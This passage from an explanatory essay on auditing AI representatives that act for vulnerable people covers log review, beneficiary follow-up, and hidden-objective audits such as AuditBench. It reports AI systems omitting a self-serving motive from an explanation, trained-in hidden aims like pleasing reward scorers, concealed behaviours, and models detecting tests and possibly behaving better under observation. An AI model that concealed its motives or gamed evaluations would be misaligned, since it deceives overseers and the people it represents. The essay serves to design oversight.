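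Agreement between the two AIs is weaker evidence, because they may make the same mistakes. If each neglected Walter's interests in 10% of cases, both would do so in 1% of cases if their mistakes were independent, but in 10% if they always made the same mistakes. The flight experiment suggests that some weaknesses are widespread, because the 18 models that usually recommended the expensive flight came from at least five of the seven model families that Wu and colleagues tested.

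Someone outside the arrangement should also read the AI's logs for a random sample of cases and for every large or irreversible decision. The logs should include the AI's working notes as well as the letters it sent. In one of So and Imas's trials, a model calculated in its notes that ending a research programme would secure the bonus, then wrote that the bonus should not be the main reason for the decision. It recommended ending the programme because of staffing and other risks, and its explanation to the chief executive didn't mention the bonus. So and Imas caution that this doesn't prove concealment, because a short explanation leaves many things out. But someone who read only that explanation would have had little reason to question it.

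A log is a poor guide to what the AI neglected to do, so before opening it, the reader should list what Walter is entitled to, such as a home-care assessment. She should then check whether the AI pursued each item. If the log attributes words to someone who doesn't speak, she should also ask whether the interpreting software has passed the message-passing test.

### Asking beneficiaries later

Some beneficiaries will later be able to judge their representative. The girl whose father managed her allowance will turn 18, and Ines was lucid again ten days after someone certified that she couldn't manage her money. These beneficiaries may know things that an outside reader can't find in a log, such as whether a school that looked suitable made a child miserable.

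The reviewer should ask for their view before showing them the AI's arguments, which might change their minds, as ACPAgent's did for some participants. For each important decision, the reviewer could proceed as follows:

1. Give the beneficiary the options and the facts that were available at the time, without saying how things turned out.
2. Ask what she would have wanted.
3. Show her what the AI recommended, what her instructor ordered and who gained.
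4. Ask whether she thinks the decision was made for her benefit, and why.

The second and fourth steps can produce different answers. An 18-year-old may still wish her parents hadn't made her wear braces but accept that they did it for her sake. She may also approve of a bad decision because she has never known anything but its results.

By the time a child is old enough to judge a decision made for her at four, the provider will probably have replaced the model several times. But a provider that serves many teenagers can ask each of them at 18 about decisions from the previous year. That would give evidence about a recent model, though not about how it treats toddlers. Similarly, answers from people who have recovered from delirium are an imperfect guide to how a model treats people with advanced dementia. The reviewer should report how many people declined to answer, because those who reply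 may be unusually angry or grateful.

This kind of review can't protect animals or people born in 2090. Backtests can check forecasts of what future people will believe, but not whether a representative was loyal to those people.

### Looking for hidden objectives

Someone could also train disloyalty into a model, and reading the model's instructions would not reveal it. In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic reported training a model to pursue a hidden aim, which was to please the automated scorers used in AI training even when users wouldn't want the result. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. The three teams with access to its internal workings and training data found the aim. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find it.

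*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test, with 56 models each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. An AI auditor investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, the guesses included the right answer in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which produced many varied texts for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that examined the model's internal activity helped with some models but were less successful overall. The best tools gave little advantage on the models that were hardest to audit.

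One of the hidden behaviours was deferring to users, which is close to what Walter's reviewer should worry about. The auditor found it in only 17 of 64 attempts using chat, and in 41 of 64 when it could also read summaries of longer test conversations. Even these figures may overstate the auditor's ability, because one right guess in ten counted as success. Every model also had a hidden behaviour, so the results don't show how often the auditor would raise a false alarm about a loyal model.

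An appointer should ask the provider to give an independent auditor access to the model's internal workings and training data. The auditor should read the model's standing instructions first, because that takes much less work and a single sentence in them can make the model favour a sponsor. An audit that finds nothing is only weak evidence that the model has no hidden objective.

Models may also recognise tests. In a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished test conversations from real ones much better than chance, though not as well as people did. An AI that behaves better when it detects a test could pass all 300 known-answer cases and still fail far more than 1% of the time in real use. Running 3,000 cases wouldn't solve this. The 5-point shift in the paired cases could also underestimate the shift in real use, although it would still be evidence of bias.

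The tester can make tests harder for the AI to recognize by changing the names and dates in old files and sending them through the same channel as real work. The reviewer should then compare the AI's recommendations in tests with those in live cases. If the AI recommends nursing homes for 40% of test patients but 55% of similar real patients, the reviewer should stop relying on the test results until somebody can explain the difference.
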